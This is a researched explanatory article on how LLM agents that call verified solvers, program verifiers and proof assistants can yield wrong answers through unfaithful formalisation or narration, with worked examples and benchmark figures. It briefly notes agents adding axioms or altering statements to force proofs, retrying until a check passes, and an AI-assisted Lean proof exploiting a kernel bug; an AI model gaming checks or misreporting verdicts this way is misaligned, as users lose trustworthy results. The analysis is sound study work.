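# Do verified tools keep their guarantees when an unverified language model agent calls them?

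## What does a verified tool guarantee, and what does an agent add to it?

Formal-methods tools are programs that answer mathematically exact questions, such as whether a formula can ever be true, whether software can ever reach an error, or whether a schedule is the cheapest possible. Their answers rest on logic and can cover every case, including the ones no tester thought to try. For decades, mostly specialists used these tools, because each has its own installation, command line and input language. Language model agents have started to change that by letting people ask questions in plain English and get answers backed by these tools. An agent here is a language model that decides which tools to call, writes their inputs and reports their outputs.

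A verified tool's guarantee covers the formal problem it receives. The agent writes that problem and also words the answer that the person reads, and neither comes with a proof. How far the person can rely on the answer therefore depends on the agent as well as the tool.

### Four kinds of tool

A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and looks for values that make it true. Its verdict is either "satisfiable", with such values attached, or "unsatisfiable", meaning that none exist. An SMT solver does the same for formulas in which some symbols have a fixed meaning, such as addition on the integers (Barrett, de Moura and Fontaine, *Proofs in Satisfiability Modulo Theories*). To prove that a condition always holds, a user submits its negation, in effect asking for a counterexample, and "unsatisfiable" then means that the condition holds. The exact wording of a verdict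 matters. For example, the solver dReal can return "δ-sat", which is easy to mistake for "satisfiable". According to *LLM2Cert* (2026), it means only that a slightly weakened version of the problem has a solution, and the original may or may not have one.

A program verifier takes a program and a property, for instance that the program never reads memory it does not own. It returns "true" if every possible run has the property and "false" if some run violates it. Model checkers also check properties, by exploring the states a system can reach. Sometimes they explore only up to a fixed number of steps, and the guarantee then covers only those steps. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in Verus, a verifier for the Rust programming language. The function scans a list of integers and returns an upper bound, and the programmer specifies that the result must be at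 least as large as every element. Verus turns this property into three SMT queries, each a search for a counterexample. One of them is about 6,000 lines long because Verus adds its own axioms about lists. If all three are "unsatisfiable", the property holds. A function that ignored the list and always returned the largest possible integer would also pass, because that integer is an upper bound for any list.

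A proof assistant takes a mathematical statement and a proof, both in a formal language, and checks the proof step by step. In the proof assistant Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. Lean also has helper programs that search for proofs. According to the Lean manual, bugs in these programs are harmless because whatever they produce must still pass the kernel. Passing the check guarantees that the statement follows from the definitions and axioms the file relies on. A guide to validating Lean proofs tells users to treat whether a theorem has a valid proof and "what does the theorem statement mean" as separate questions. The guide classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. For high-risk cases, it recommends writing the statement separately, in a trusted environment, and checking that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement.

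A mathematical optimiser takes decision variables, constraints on them and a quantity to minimise or maximise, such as the cost of a delivery plan. It returns a solution and, if it finishes, the verdict "optimal". This means that the solution meets the constraints and that no better solution exists. Anyone can check the first claim by putting in the numbers, but *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) points out that there is nothing to inspect for the second. A proof has to rule out every cheaper plan. If the plan costs 40 and costs are whole numbers, for example, the proof must show that no plan that meets the constraints costs 39 or less. Many commercial optimisers calculate with rounded numbers and promise optimality only within a set tolerance.

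### Soundness and completeness

A tool is sound if its positive verdicts are always true, so a sound verifier never proves a property that the program lacks. It is complete if it reaches a positive verdict whenever the property holds. People who write about SAT solvers often define completeness by the negative verdict instead, requiring every "satisfiable" answer to be correct. The two definitions are equivalent for a solver that always finishes.

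Safety depends mostly on soundness, and the scoring rules of SV-COMP, the annual competition for program verifiers, reflect this. According to *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026), a verifier earns 2 points for a correct proof, loses 32 for a wrong one, and loses 16 for a false alarm. It therefore needs sixteen correct proofs to make up for one wrong one.

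With enough time and memory, a SAT solver can be both sound and complete. No program verifier can be sound, complete and certain to finish on every program, because Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Real tools therefore sometimes return "unknown" or time out. Shah and colleagues ran several solvers on 4,086 Verus queries that they had not used in development. Their own solver, Sundance, settled 90.2% within a minute, and the established solver cvc5 settled 95.3%. Every query came from a project that the solver Z3 had already verified, so the unsettled ones were, as far as anyone knows, true statements that the tool failed to prove in time. An agent that reports such a timeout as "the property fails" introduces an error that the tool did not make.

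### Three senses of trust

Calling a tool "verified" or "trusted" can mean quite different things. In the most demanding sense, someone has proved the tool's own code correct. Researchers have done this for several SAT solvers, usually inside a proof assistant, though the proofs vary in what they cover. According to *Who Verifies the Verifiers?* (2020), the proof for the solver versat shows that its "unsatisfiable" answers are right but doesn't cover "satisfiable" answers or whether the solver ever stops. These solvers have also been slow. The same paper puts another of them at up to a hundred times slower than the best conventional solvers, and *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) attributes the gap to low-level optimisations whose correctness is extremely hard to prove. The gap has since narrowed. According to *Formal Verification of Romanov's Triplet Logic* (2026), IsaSAT,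 a later proved solver, comes close to unproved ones on some benchmarks.

Most solvers in everyday use have no such proof. Shah and colleagues count 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5, the two SMT solvers that program verifiers mainly rely on. Philipp found soundness defects in five solvers, including Z3. In one test, the constraints required a set B to contain 0, lie within {0, 1, 2, 3} and have four elements in its union with itself. Z3 answered "unsatisfiable", although B = {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three constraints. The defects affect rarely used features, and Z3's maintainers closed Philipp's three reports within days. But a verifier that sent Z3 a query triggering such a defect would accept a false proof without warning.

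Proof assistants have a much smaller core to trust, called the kernel, but it is also code. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The disproof exploited a kernel bug to make Lean accept it. The developers pushed a fix one hour after the bug report, according to the account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to Lean's release notes (2026), an outside checker, nanoda, did not share the bug but had previously had a different one. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) built another checker and proved only parts of the kernel correct.

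A tool can also be verified in another sense, one answer at a time. It issues a certificate with each answer, which is evidence that a separate program, the checker, can validate. For "satisfiable", the certificate is the list of values, and for "unsatisfiable", it is a chain of small steps that ends in a contradiction. The checker can be far smaller than the solver, and if the checker is sound, a bug in the solver cannot cause a wrong answer to be accepted. *Industrial-Strength Formally Certified SAT Solving* (2009) argues that this approach is more practical because a proof about a solver's code must be redone for each new version, while a checker can keep validating the new version's answers. However, Shah and colleagues note that program verifiers do not check the proofs their solvers can produce.

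The remaining sense, tool qualification, comes from safety standards. Under the rules for aircraft software, for example, engineers may rely on a qualified tool's output without rechecking it each time. Qualification is based on evidence about how the tool's makers built and tested it and about the job it will do. It doesn't require a proof of the code or a certificate for every answer.

A tool can have any one of these kinds of backing without the others, and all of them concern the formal input as the tool reads it. Philipp found a case where a tool misread its input. Solver input files can contain commands that withdraw earlier assumptions. Sundance ignored those commands, merged everything in the file into one problem and issued a proof that this merged problem was unsatisfiable. Philipp's verified checker correctly accepted the proof, which was valid but did not answer the question in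 the file. Sundance made this mistake on a file with an exact, published meaning, whereas an agent has to start from English, which is easier to misread.

### What the agent adds

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, divide an agent's work with a solver into three steps:

1. Formalisation: the language model turns the user's question into a formula.
2. Decision: the solver returns a verdict on the formula, with a certificate that a checker validates.
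3. Narration: the language model turns the verdict into the answer that the user reads.

A fixed rule connects the verdict to the question. If the formula describes a violation of some property, "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds and "satisfiable" means that it fails. Huang and Deng prove a lemma that reading the verdict by this rule gives the true answer to the user's question, provided that the solver decides its formula correctly and that the formula and the rule are faithful to the question. Proofs and certificates can support the condition about the solver. But faithfulness depends on whether the formula matches what the user meant, and Huang and Deng assume it. Neither the lemma nor any certificate covers whether the agent's final sentence matches the verdict.

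The agent's formalisation is faithful if it means what the user meant, and its narration is faithful if it reports what the verdict establishes.

Agents already do this kind of work with real tools. *FM Meets AI*, by Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz, presents a set of "skills", instruction files that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code load when they need them. With the skills, an agent can look up more than 60 verifiers and 20 test generators, pick one from the competition rankings, run it in an isolated container and interpret the result. In one trial, a user asked whether a C program handled memory safely. Without the skills, the agent found no verifier installed and used runtime checks instead, which can miss errors on inputs that weren't run. With them, it noticed that the program used linked lists, found that the verifier PredatorHP had come first in that category, and ran it.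 Both attempts reached the right answer, as in most of the five trials, but with the skills the answer was based on a verifier's result.

The trials are a demonstration with a single model, and they leave the agent's own steps largely untested. Beyer and colleagues treat the translation of natural-language problems into logic as a separate research topic, outside their scope. In the trial where the agent generated a Java program for a verifier to check, the agent also wrote the conditions the program had to meet. The researchers also have not connected the agent to the programs that validate verifiers' certificates. Doing so would have helped little with the memory-safety question, because the 2026 competition supported no certificates for "true" verdicts on that property. The user who asked that question was relying on PredatorHP itself, which has a good record.

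Stating a property formally is hard for people too. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes building a small SAT solver for which Spiwack wrote the specifications and a coding agent wrote the code and the proofs. Spiwack has a doctorate on proofs of programs, but still got one specification wrong at first, a condition about 50 lines long that the solver had to maintain while running. A larger proof relied on that condition, so an omission could make the proof fail and reveal the error, whereas a mistake in the top-level requirement may cause no failure.

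### The valve and the pump

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to check the controller of a small plant against one requirement: the valve may be open while the pump runs only in maintenance mode. Let v stand for "the valve is open", p for "the pump runs" and m for "the plant is in maintenance mode". The engineer means

(v and p) implies m

or, in words, whenever the valve is open and the pump is running, the plant is in maintenance mode. The three variables allow eight combinations, and this formula forbids exactly one of them: open valve, running pump, normal operation.

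The agent might plausibly write this instead:

(v and m) implies p

The rule now says that the pump must run whenever the valve is open in maintenance mode. It uses the right conditions, but the agent misread what "only" restricts. This formula also forbids one combination, but a different one, in which the valve is open and the pump is stopped in maintenance mode. The engineer has no objection to that.

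One example controller opens the valve whenever the pump starts and closes it whenever the pump stops, regardless of the mode. It can reach four states.

| Valve | Pump | Mode | Engineer's rule | Agent's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | stopped | normal | met | met |
| closed | stopped | maintenance | met | met |
| open | running | normal | **broken** | met |
| open | running | maintenance | met | met |

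The verifier searches for a reachable state that breaks the agent's rule, which is one where the valve is open, the controller is in maintenance mode and the pump is stopped. In this controller the pump is always running when the valve is open, so no such state exists, and the verifier returns "proved". The certificate is very short, and a sound checker can accept it. With the engineer's formula, the verifier would have returned the third row of the table as a counterexample.

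The verifier's result is still correct, because the controller satisfies the formula that the agent submitted. A verifier whose own code had been proved correct, or one qualified for aircraft software, would correctly return the same result. The false statement is the agent's report to the engineer that the controller meets the requirement.

The same mistake can also cause a false alarm. The verifier would reject a controller that opens the valve only in maintenance mode with the pump stopped, even though that controller is safe under the engineer's rule. The rejection would at least give the engineer a reason to check the formula, whereas a result of "proved" would not.

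## When does a guarantee survive a chain with an unverified step?

The engineer with the valve and the pump got a wrong answer even though the verifier worked correctly. Huang and Deng model the whole process mathematically. Their model shows which conditions would have prevented the error and gives a limit on how often such errors can happen.

### From question to answer

The model covers yes-or-no questions about whether some property holds. Each question goes through the same chain:

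question → formula → verdict with certificate → checker → answer

Huang and Deng treat the agent's two steps, formalisation and narration, as random because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Here φ is the formula, D(φ) is the solver's verdict on it, and ρ is the fixed rule that turns "unsatisfiable" into "holds" and "satisfiable" into "fails".

Huang and Deng make two assumptions:

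- **Faithfulness:** the formula and the reading rule fit the question, so that ρ(D(φ)) is the true answer.
- **Correct decision:** the solver is sound and complete, so it returns "satisfiable" exactly when φ is satisfiable.

The lemma from the previous section follows because the solver's verdict on φ is correct, and reading a correct verdict on a faithful formula gives the true answer. The model does not cover timeouts, because Huang and Deng keep only formulas that the solver decides.

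Longer arguments need more assumptions. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) proves a similar result for multi-step reasoning in which a solver checks each step. The result assumes that the formal representations are faithful, the premises don't contradict each other, no steps are circular, and the parser, solver and rule checker are trustworthy.

The certificate must also cover the exact text that the rest of the chain uses. Philipp handles this for Verus, the Rust verifier. A validator checks the last stage of Verus's translation into solver queries and then outputs the text it checked, which the next program certifies. This works because the translation starts from a formal language rather than English. According to *CPUNeSy* (2026), pipelines that join language models to solvers treat the execution as reliable once a formal problem exists, without checking whether the source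 supports the problem's premises.

### Adding up the failures

Let φ* be the formula that the user actually intended. Huang and Deng define success separately for each step:

- Formalisation succeeds if the agent's formula gets the same verdict as the intended one: D(φ) = D(φ*).
- Decision succeeds if the verdict v that leaves the checker is the correct one: v = D(φ).
- Narration succeeds if the agent's conclusion is ρ(v).

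If all three succeed, the agent's conclusion is ρ(v) = ρ(D(φ)) = ρ(D(φ*)), which is the true answer. A wrong answer therefore requires at least one failure. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

P(wrong answer) ≤ P(formalisation fails) + P(decision fails) + P(narration fails)

Suppose formalisation fails on 5% of questions, decision on 0% and narration on 2%. The decision step never fails because every solver verdict passes a sound checker. At most 7% of answers are then wrong, and a better solver could not lower that bound.

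The bound doesn't require the failures to be independent, but how close the true rate comes to 7% depends on how they overlap. Two errors can cancel out on a yes-or-no question, because an agent that misreports the verdict on a bad formula may end up with the right answer. If the agent always gives one of the two answers, the rate is 7% when the failures never coincide, 6.8% when they are independent, and 3% when narration fails only on questions that the agent has already formalised badly. If a plan relies on ten answers, each with a 7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 70%, and about 52% if the errors are independent.

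Formalisation can succeed in this sense even when the formula misstates the requirement. For example, a controller that opens the valve only in maintenance mode with the pump running meets both the engineer's rule and the agent's mistaken one, so the verdict is "proved" either way. Proving a formula stricter than the requirement also proves the requirement. The share of unfaithful formulas is therefore an upper limit on the formalisation term.

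### Why a counterexample is easier to question

An unfaithful formula can cause a false alarm or a false proof, and users are more likely to notice the false alarm. In *Sanity checks in formal verification*, Kupferman (2006) observed that model checkers can support a negative answer with a counterexample, but most give no further information with a positive one.

A counterexample is a concrete situation that someone can test. *FCP* (2026) describes a system for verifying artifacts that language models generate, such as hardware designs. The system replays every counterexample in a simulator and compares the simulation with the counterexample cycle by cycle. The replay confirms that the design behaves as the counterexample shows, but someone who knows the requirement still has to judge whether that behaviour is wrong. In the valve example's false alarm, the engineer could inspect the reported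 state, find nothing wrong with it, and go back to the formula, but a proof that no violation exists contains no such state to inspect.

Sometimes the counterexample shows that the original problem was wrong. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, tested a dataset problem claiming that a single constant C bounds an approximation error in every case. For the function e^z, one case of the claim reduces to |z| ≤ C|z|², which fails for every C when z is nonzero and close enough to zero. The Lean translation was faithful and the language models judging it had approved it, and only a numerical test exposed the false claim.

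Which verdict comes with an example depends on the question. If a dispatcher asks for a delivery schedule, "satisfiable" comes with a schedule to inspect, and an absurd route may reveal a missing constraint. "Unsatisfiable" means that no schedule meets the constraints, perhaps because the agent invented one of them. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) makes that verdict easier to examine by extracting a minimal set of constraints that cannot all hold together, which it gives to the language model for repair, with mixed results. The paper also notes that existing repair loops react only to the solver's error messages. A formula that is well formed but unfaithful triggers no error message, so these loops leave it uncorrected.

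### What gets through the tool

Users often see only the results that a tool has accepted, and the error rate among those can be much higher than among all formalisations. Suppose an agent formalises 1,000 questions and 10% of its formulas are unfaithful. The tool proves 90% of the unfaithful formulas but only 30% of the faithful ones.

| Formula | Written | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 900 | 270 |
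| Unfaithful | 100 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 360 |

A quarter of the accepted results, 90 of 360, are unfaithful. This calculation requires all three rates to describe the same set of questions, but it does not require independence. Some of the 90 properties may still hold, so the unfaithful results are not necessarily all false.

A tool might accept unfaithful formulas more often than faithful ones because many of them are easier to prove. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used sets of Lean problems and found that leaving out part of a problem typically makes the formal statement weaker and so easier to prove. They also describe the formal version of problem 124 from a list of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. It was weaker than Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until the AI system Aristotle found a trivial proof.

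Other mistakes make a statement impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave 20 such statements to two AI provers, which solved none. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. A proof tool therefore screens out errors that make a statement unprovable, but not errors that make it easy to prove.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula for any filter that sometimes accepts wrong candidates. If p is the share of candidates that are correct, τ the rate at which the filter accepts correct ones and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, the correct share of accepted results is

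τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

With the numbers above, this is 0.27 / 0.36, or 75%. If τ and f are equal, acceptance reveals nothing about faithfulness.

A filter that checks meaning can do much better. Mei and Douglas combined language-model review with numerical tests and a search for empty proofs, and tried this on 471 formal statements, of which 289 were incorrect, some deliberately. The combined checks accepted 100 of the 182 correct statements and only 5 of the incorrect ones. Incorrect statements fell from 61% of the full set to 4.8% of those accepted, but the checks also flagged 45% of the correct statements.

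### Trying until something passes

Suppose the property the user asked about is false. A sound tool will never prove a faithful formula for it, so any "proved" result must come from an unfaithful formula. If 10% of attempts produce an unfaithful formula and the tool proves 90% of those formulas, each attempt has a 9% chance of a false pass. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%.

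This example is also illustrative and assumes that attempts are independent, that each has the same 9% chance on this question, and that the agent writes a new formula after every rejection until one passes. Rerunning the solver on the same formula would not have this effect. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes repeated independent checks of one fixed input, which can make an unreliable verifier more reliable, from trying different candidate answers, which is a form of search.

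Real attempts are rarely independent. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates imply only 61% (which matches the figure above by coincidence), because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. False passes could cluster in the same way. In the extreme case, an agent would misread the same 9% of questions on every attempt and never misread the others, so ten attempts would give a false pass on only 9% of questions.

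Feedback also makes later attempts depend on earlier ones. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that query the solver Z3 over several turns and use its responses to repair their formulas. This can fix real mistakes, but it could also steer an agent towards whatever passes, and the chance of a false pass could then exceed 61%.

Evidence suggests that results deserve less trust when they take more attempts. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), Rao, Yu and colleagues asked human experts to recheck mathematics answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts found 28% wrong among answers that had passed after two attempts, 35% after three or four, and 49% after five to eight. Two language models that judged the hardest group found only 24% and 13% wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains a similar pattern in programming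 tasks. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, and false passes are more likely on the harder ones that remain. If a false pass is harmful enough, the best number of attempts is zero. Neither study involves formalisations, but the same effect can occur with any filter that sometimes accepts a wrong candidate.

### Proofs from contradictory premises

An agent can also prove any statement by writing premises that contradict each other. Suppose the premises include both A and "not A", and let B be any statement. Since A is true, "A or B" is also true. But "not A" rules out A, so B must be true.

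Solvers can also prove any goal from contradictory premises, though by a different method. To prove a goal, a solver looks for a situation in which all the premises are true and the goal is false. If the premises contradict each other, no situation makes them all true, so the verdict for every goal is "unsatisfiable", which counts as a proof. Suppose the agent describes the plant with three premises: the plant is in normal mode, the pump is running, and the pump never runs in normal mode. The solver would then prove both the engineer's rule and its opposite, each with a valid certificate.

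Real contradictions can be hard to see. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb, 2025) gives an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program searches the list [42, 43] for the number 47 and then asserts that the element it found equals 45. The search function's specification guarantees a result that cannot exist for this input, so the false assertion follows from it.

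Mei and Douglas found a subtler case in mathematics. A reference work lists certain complex zeros of a function in order of absolute value. The agent's Lean version instead ordered them by real part, from smallest to largest. No such list can exist, because the zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to zero and there is no smallest one. Every language-model judge approved the statement, and the proof compiled. A test exposed the problem by replacing the goal with a meaningless placeholder and checking whether the proof still worked, which would mean it had never depended on the goal.

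A rule can also be true only because the situation it covers never occurs. "Whenever the alarm sounds, the valve closes" is true of any plant whose alarm cannot sound. *FCP* labels a property "vacuous" if it can prove that the triggering situation is unreachable. This test would not have caught the agent's error with the valve and the pump, because the agent's rule applies when the valve is open in maintenance mode, and the example controller does reach that state.

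Checks for false or contradictory statements may miss most unfaithful formalisations. *ProofPatch* (2026) tested Lean statements for counterexamples and contradictory premises. It flagged 47 statements and was wrong about only two, but it caught 5 to 8% of the unfaithful ones. The unfaithful statements it missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, for example because a "for all" was misplaced.

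Premises can also be false without producing a contradiction that the tool can easily find. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes an agent-written Lean proof that takes some results from earlier papers as premises. An agent found errors in two of these premises. One was a faithful translation of a false published claim, and the other did not match its source. Deriving a formal contradiction from them would not have been easy.

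### The chain as a contract

Engineers who combine parts from different makers often specify each part with an assume-guarantee contract, which states what the part may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a definition in which a part fulfils its contract if everything it does either meets the guarantee or happens while the assumption is false.

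A verified tool's contract with the user would look like this:

- **Assumption:** the formula and the reading rule are faithful to the user's question.
- **Guarantee:** reading the verdict by the rule gives the true answer.

A sound and complete solver fulfils this contract even if the agent sends it nonsense, because the contract requires nothing when its assumption is false. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, calculates the probability that a system satisfies "assumption implies guarantee". That probability is 100% for the solver in the earlier illustration, although 5% of its verdicts lead to the wrong answer. To judge reliability, the user needs the probability that the guarantee itself holds, which is 95%.

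Contracts compose when each part guarantees what the next part assumes. The solver's contract assumes that the formula expresses what the engineer meant, so the agent would have to guarantee that, but at best it has a measured error rate. A fixed program can apply the reading rule to the solver's output, but it cannot determine what the engineer meant.

Xiao and colleagues built a monitor that checks contracts while an agent works. In one of their examples, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation and guarantees that the agent gives refunds only within the authorised limit. If the assumption fails, the monitor marks the contract as "idle" rather than recording a broken guarantee. It can do this because its assumptions are about things a program can test, such as tool calls, permissions and counters. A program cannot test in the same way whether the agent's formula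 is faithful to the engineer's requirement. An accurate report to the engineer would therefore say that the controller meets the formula, but that nobody has checked whether the formula expresses the requirement.

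## How often does the agent give a solver or verifier the wrong problem?

The previous section used illustrative error rates, such as 5% and 10%. Measured rates depend heavily on the task, the model and how researchers judge faithfulness. On short programming problems, the best agents in the 2026 studies below failed to write a faithful specification about 3% to 22% of the time. None of these studies covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may do better.

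Early results were much worse. In 2022 Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, perfectly translated 38 of 150 competition mathematics problems (25%) into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle. In 2023 Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM used language models to translate reasoning questions into formal problems and left the reasoning to a solver. Logic-LM returned the solver's error messages to the model so that it could fix the formula, and LINC took a majority vote over several translations. The evaluations of these systems mostly measured how often the final answer was correct, which overstates how accurate the translations were when a wrong formula happens to give the right answer.

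### Errors that the tool accepts

A solver or verifier rejects input that breaks the rules of its language. In the valve and pump example, "(v and p implies m" has an unclosed bracket, "(v and q) implies m" uses an undeclared name, and "v + 2" adds a number to a true-or-false value. The tool returns an error message, and the agent can correct the formula and try again.

The mistakes in the next table trigger no error message.

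| Mistake | What the user means | What the agent writes | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantifier | One valve can shut off every pump | Every pump has a valve that can shut it off | Proof of a weaker claim |
| Dropped condition | Return a shortest list from the collection | Return a list as short as the shortest one in the collection | Proof of a weaker claim |
| Reversed implication | Whenever the alarm sounds, the valve closes | Whenever the valve closes, the alarm sounds | Proof of a different claim |
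| Missing premise | The pump is off, and only the pump moves water, so no water flows | The pump is off, so no water flows | No proof of a true conclusion |
| Conclusion used as a premise | Show that the sequence is arithmetic | Assume that the sequence is arithmetic, then show it | Empty proof |
| Shifted range | Add up terms 1 to n | Add up terms 0 to n − 1 | No proof, or proof of a different claim |

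*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of specifications for the Rust verifier Verus, describes a generated specification that omitted the condition that the returned list must be in the collection. If the collection contains the lists [1, 2] and [3], the function should return [3], but the generated specification would also allow [9]. Verus accepted the code because it met this weaker specification.

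*Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) shows the last two mistakes, which an older translation model made on the same school problem. The task is to use a formula involving the sum of a sequence's first n terms to prove that the sequence is arithmetic, meaning that each term exceeds the previous one by the same amount. In one attempt, the model listed this conclusion among the premises, so the proof was trivial. In the other, it added up the wrong terms and produced a statement that nobody could prove.

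All six are honest mistakes. Agents sometimes also add axioms or change a statement to get a proof through, which is a separate problem.

### Why compile rates overstate faithfulness

Many studies report how often a model's formal output compiles, because a program can check that automatically. But an agent that revises its output until it compiles can reach a compile rate of 100% without making the output any more faithful to the original problem.

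Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *VeriBench*. They gave agents Python functions with documentation and tests, and asked for a Lean version of each function with theorems about its behaviour. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rated how closely the agent's theorems matched a human-curated reference, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

| System | Files that typecheck | Estimated equivalence |
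|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single attempt | 31% | 0.105 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 0.098 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0.102 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 0.156 |

The first two rows use the same model. In the single attempt, the model had one worked example and no feedback, while in Claude Code it could run Lean and fix what Lean rejected. Feedback more than tripled the share of files that typecheck, but estimated equivalence stayed about the same. A Lean file can typecheck with proofs missing if a placeholder marks each gap. Codex fully proved only 24% of the theorems it stated, and Claude Code 11%.

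An equivalence score of 0.10 is an average rating, not the share of theorems that were faithful, and an agent can lose points by proving different true theorems or fewer of them. Miranda and colleagues did not calibrate this judge against human ratings, although a similar judge using another model agreed moderately with them. The Gemini result also comes from a partly different set of tasks. The agents started from Python code, so the benchmark does not directly measure translation from English.

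Passing a verifier is a stricter test than compiling, but a specification that passes can still state the wrong problem. *VerusEval* tested five models on writing specifications and proofs for 762 programming tasks, and Verus accepted 7,081 of the scorable results. The evaluation then checked whether each specification was non-empty, whether it gave the right answers on concrete examples, and whether Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference. Only 42.3% passed all three checks.

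Some of the remaining specifications were correct. The checks flagged 53.5% of the accepted specifications, but for more than half of those flagged, the only evidence was that Verus had failed to prove equivalence. About 24% of the accepted specifications had direct evidence against them, such as a wrong answer on an example. Reviewers also examined 61 references that seemed suspicious and found likely defects in 36.

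Acceptance was some evidence that a specification matched the reference. Verus could prove 47% of the accepted specifications equivalent to the reference, compared with 14.5% of those whose proofs had failed. In the previous section's illustration, by contrast, the tool accepted unfaithful formulas more often than faithful ones. But a higher acceptance rate did not reliably mean better specifications. With the same workflow, Verus accepted 88.6% of the results from DeepSeek-Reasoner and 64.6% of those from Llama 4 Maverick, yet on the tasks where both had scores, their specifications matched the references about equally often. All five models, including GPT-4o, were well behind the best available when the study came out in October 2026.

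### Specifications for programming problems

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu et al., 2026) tested translation from English more directly. It asked agents to write a Verus specification for each of 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Each specification had one condition defining which inputs are valid and another defining which outputs are correct.

Their simplest example asks for the leftmost position of a number k in a sorted list, or −1 if k is not there. They show four ways to get the specification wrong:

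- The input condition requires every element to be larger than the one before, which excludes valid lists with repeated numbers.
- The input condition does not require the list to be sorted.
- The output condition never allows −1.
- The output condition allows any position of k, even if it is not the leftmost.

Two of these mistakes would probably be noticed, because a correct binary search would fail verification if the specification allowed unsorted lists or ruled out −1. The other two could hide the same bug, in which the program returns any position where it finds k. That program would pass if the output condition allowed any position, or if the input condition excluded repeated numbers, because k would then have only one position.

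Agarwal and colleagues tested the agents' specifications on concrete cases, an average of more than 200 per problem. The cases came from Codeforces' official tests and from "hacks", inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's programs. A specification had to accept every valid input and correct output, and reject every invalid input and wrong output.

| Model | Passed every test | Accepted everything it should | Difference (points) |
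|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% | 18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% | 7.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% | 7.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% | 3.3 |

The last column is the share of tasks on which the specification accepted everything it should but also something it shouldn't. For GPT-5.3-Codex, this happened on almost a fifth of the tasks. An agent was unlikely to notice, because the three sample tests it could run before submitting contained only valid inputs and correct outputs.

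The overall failure rates include errors that a user would notice. Many of the weaker models' files did not compile, and each agent had a limit of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. Gemini's 22% failure rate is therefore not the rate at which it would mislead a user. But a finite set of tests can miss errors, so some specifications that passed may also be unfaithful.

Failure to understand the problem explains only some of these errors. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and had a recorded attempt at an ordinary Python program. The program was correct for 153 of them (82%), so an agent's skill at writing code is a poor guide to whether it can state what the code should do.

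### Missing premises in contracts

Programming problems usually state their conditions, but contracts often rely on things both parties take for granted. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (June 2026) tested five models on 610 examples based on real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a contract clause with a statement. The statement is "entailed" if it must be true when the clause is, "contradicted" if it cannot be, and "neutral" otherwise.

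In one example, a clause lets the recipient use confidential information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The statement to be labeled is that the recipient may not use the information for any purpose that the agreement doesn't state. Under a strict standard, the correct label is "neutral", because the statement follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, and the clause doesn't guarantee that. Many readers would nevertheless say that the statement follows. When the researchers applied this standard to 400 examples from an existing dataset, 71 changed from "entailed" to "neutral".

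When the models answered directly, they often supplied such bridging assumptions themselves. Depending on the model, 12% to 30% of all examples were neutral but labelled "entailed". This error fell to 1% to 13% when the models translated the text into logic and the solver Z3 decided the label. But the translations often left out something the solver needed, so Z3 returned "neutral" for statements that did follow. Four of the five models were less accurate overall with the solver, partly because some of their code never ran.

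Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the exception. Its accuracy rose from 63.1% to 74.5% with the solver. After up to three rounds of repair, every translation ran, but about a quarter of the final labels were still wrong. The paper's breakdown of these errors by type adds up to only 12%, so the exact rate is uncertain. The other four were older or smaller models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-72B.

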